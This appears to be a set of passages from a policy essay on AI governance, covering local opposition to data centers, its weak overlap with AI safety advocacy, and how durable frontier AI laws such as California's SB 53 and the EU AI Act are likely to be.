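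Most opposition to data centers has little to do with AI safety. The publication Transformer reports little cohesion between communities fighting data centers and researchers worried about superhuman AI. It quotes a former climate activist, now working on AI safety, who thinks many opponents are mistaken about how data centers use water. He fears that an alliance with them would overwhelm the people who worry about losing control of AI. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, replies that technical people underestimate what the public can understand.

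A refusal can still affect frontier AI by making computing power scarcer or more expensive, but any one refusal probably has little effect. Project Blue's developer soon continued its plans outside Tucson's city limits, using a design that needs less water.

Opposition to data centers may matter mainly because it has shown candidates that voters will turn up to a meeting about AI if it affects their own town. A campaign for safety rules could try to build on that interest, for example by asking companies to accept independent testing in return for a building permit. AIPI's June survey suggested that some opponents would accept a local data center on terms like these, but a town council can't judge whether the tests are any good.

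### Changes of government and a short record

The clearest reversal, Trump's cancellation of Biden's order, followed a change of government, which is a common way for policies to end. In "After Enactment" (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked federal programs from 1971 to 2003 and found that a program was more likely to die or shrink when the party balance in Congress moved away from the coalition that had created it. These programs were laws with budgets. An executive order has less protection, and more public knowledge of Biden's might have made little difference to its survival.

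But changes of government explain only some of the record. The same California governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, and Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission both when the AI Act passed and when the EU postponed much of it. No state that passed a frontier AI law has yet had a new government hostile to that law. California elected a new governor in November 2026, and President Trump can veto bills passed by the new Congress until his term ends in January 2029.

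The laws are also new. SB 53 has been in force for 11 months, and the EU gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models four months ago. Patashnik's own cases show that early verdicts can mislead. Three years after the Tax Reform Act passed, its low rates were still in place, but Congress raised the top rate in the fourth year and again in the seventh. Three years after airline deregulation, airlines were losing money in a recession, and Braniff, one of the largest, was a few months from collapse. After three years, an observer could easily have expected the tax reform to last and the old airline rules to return.
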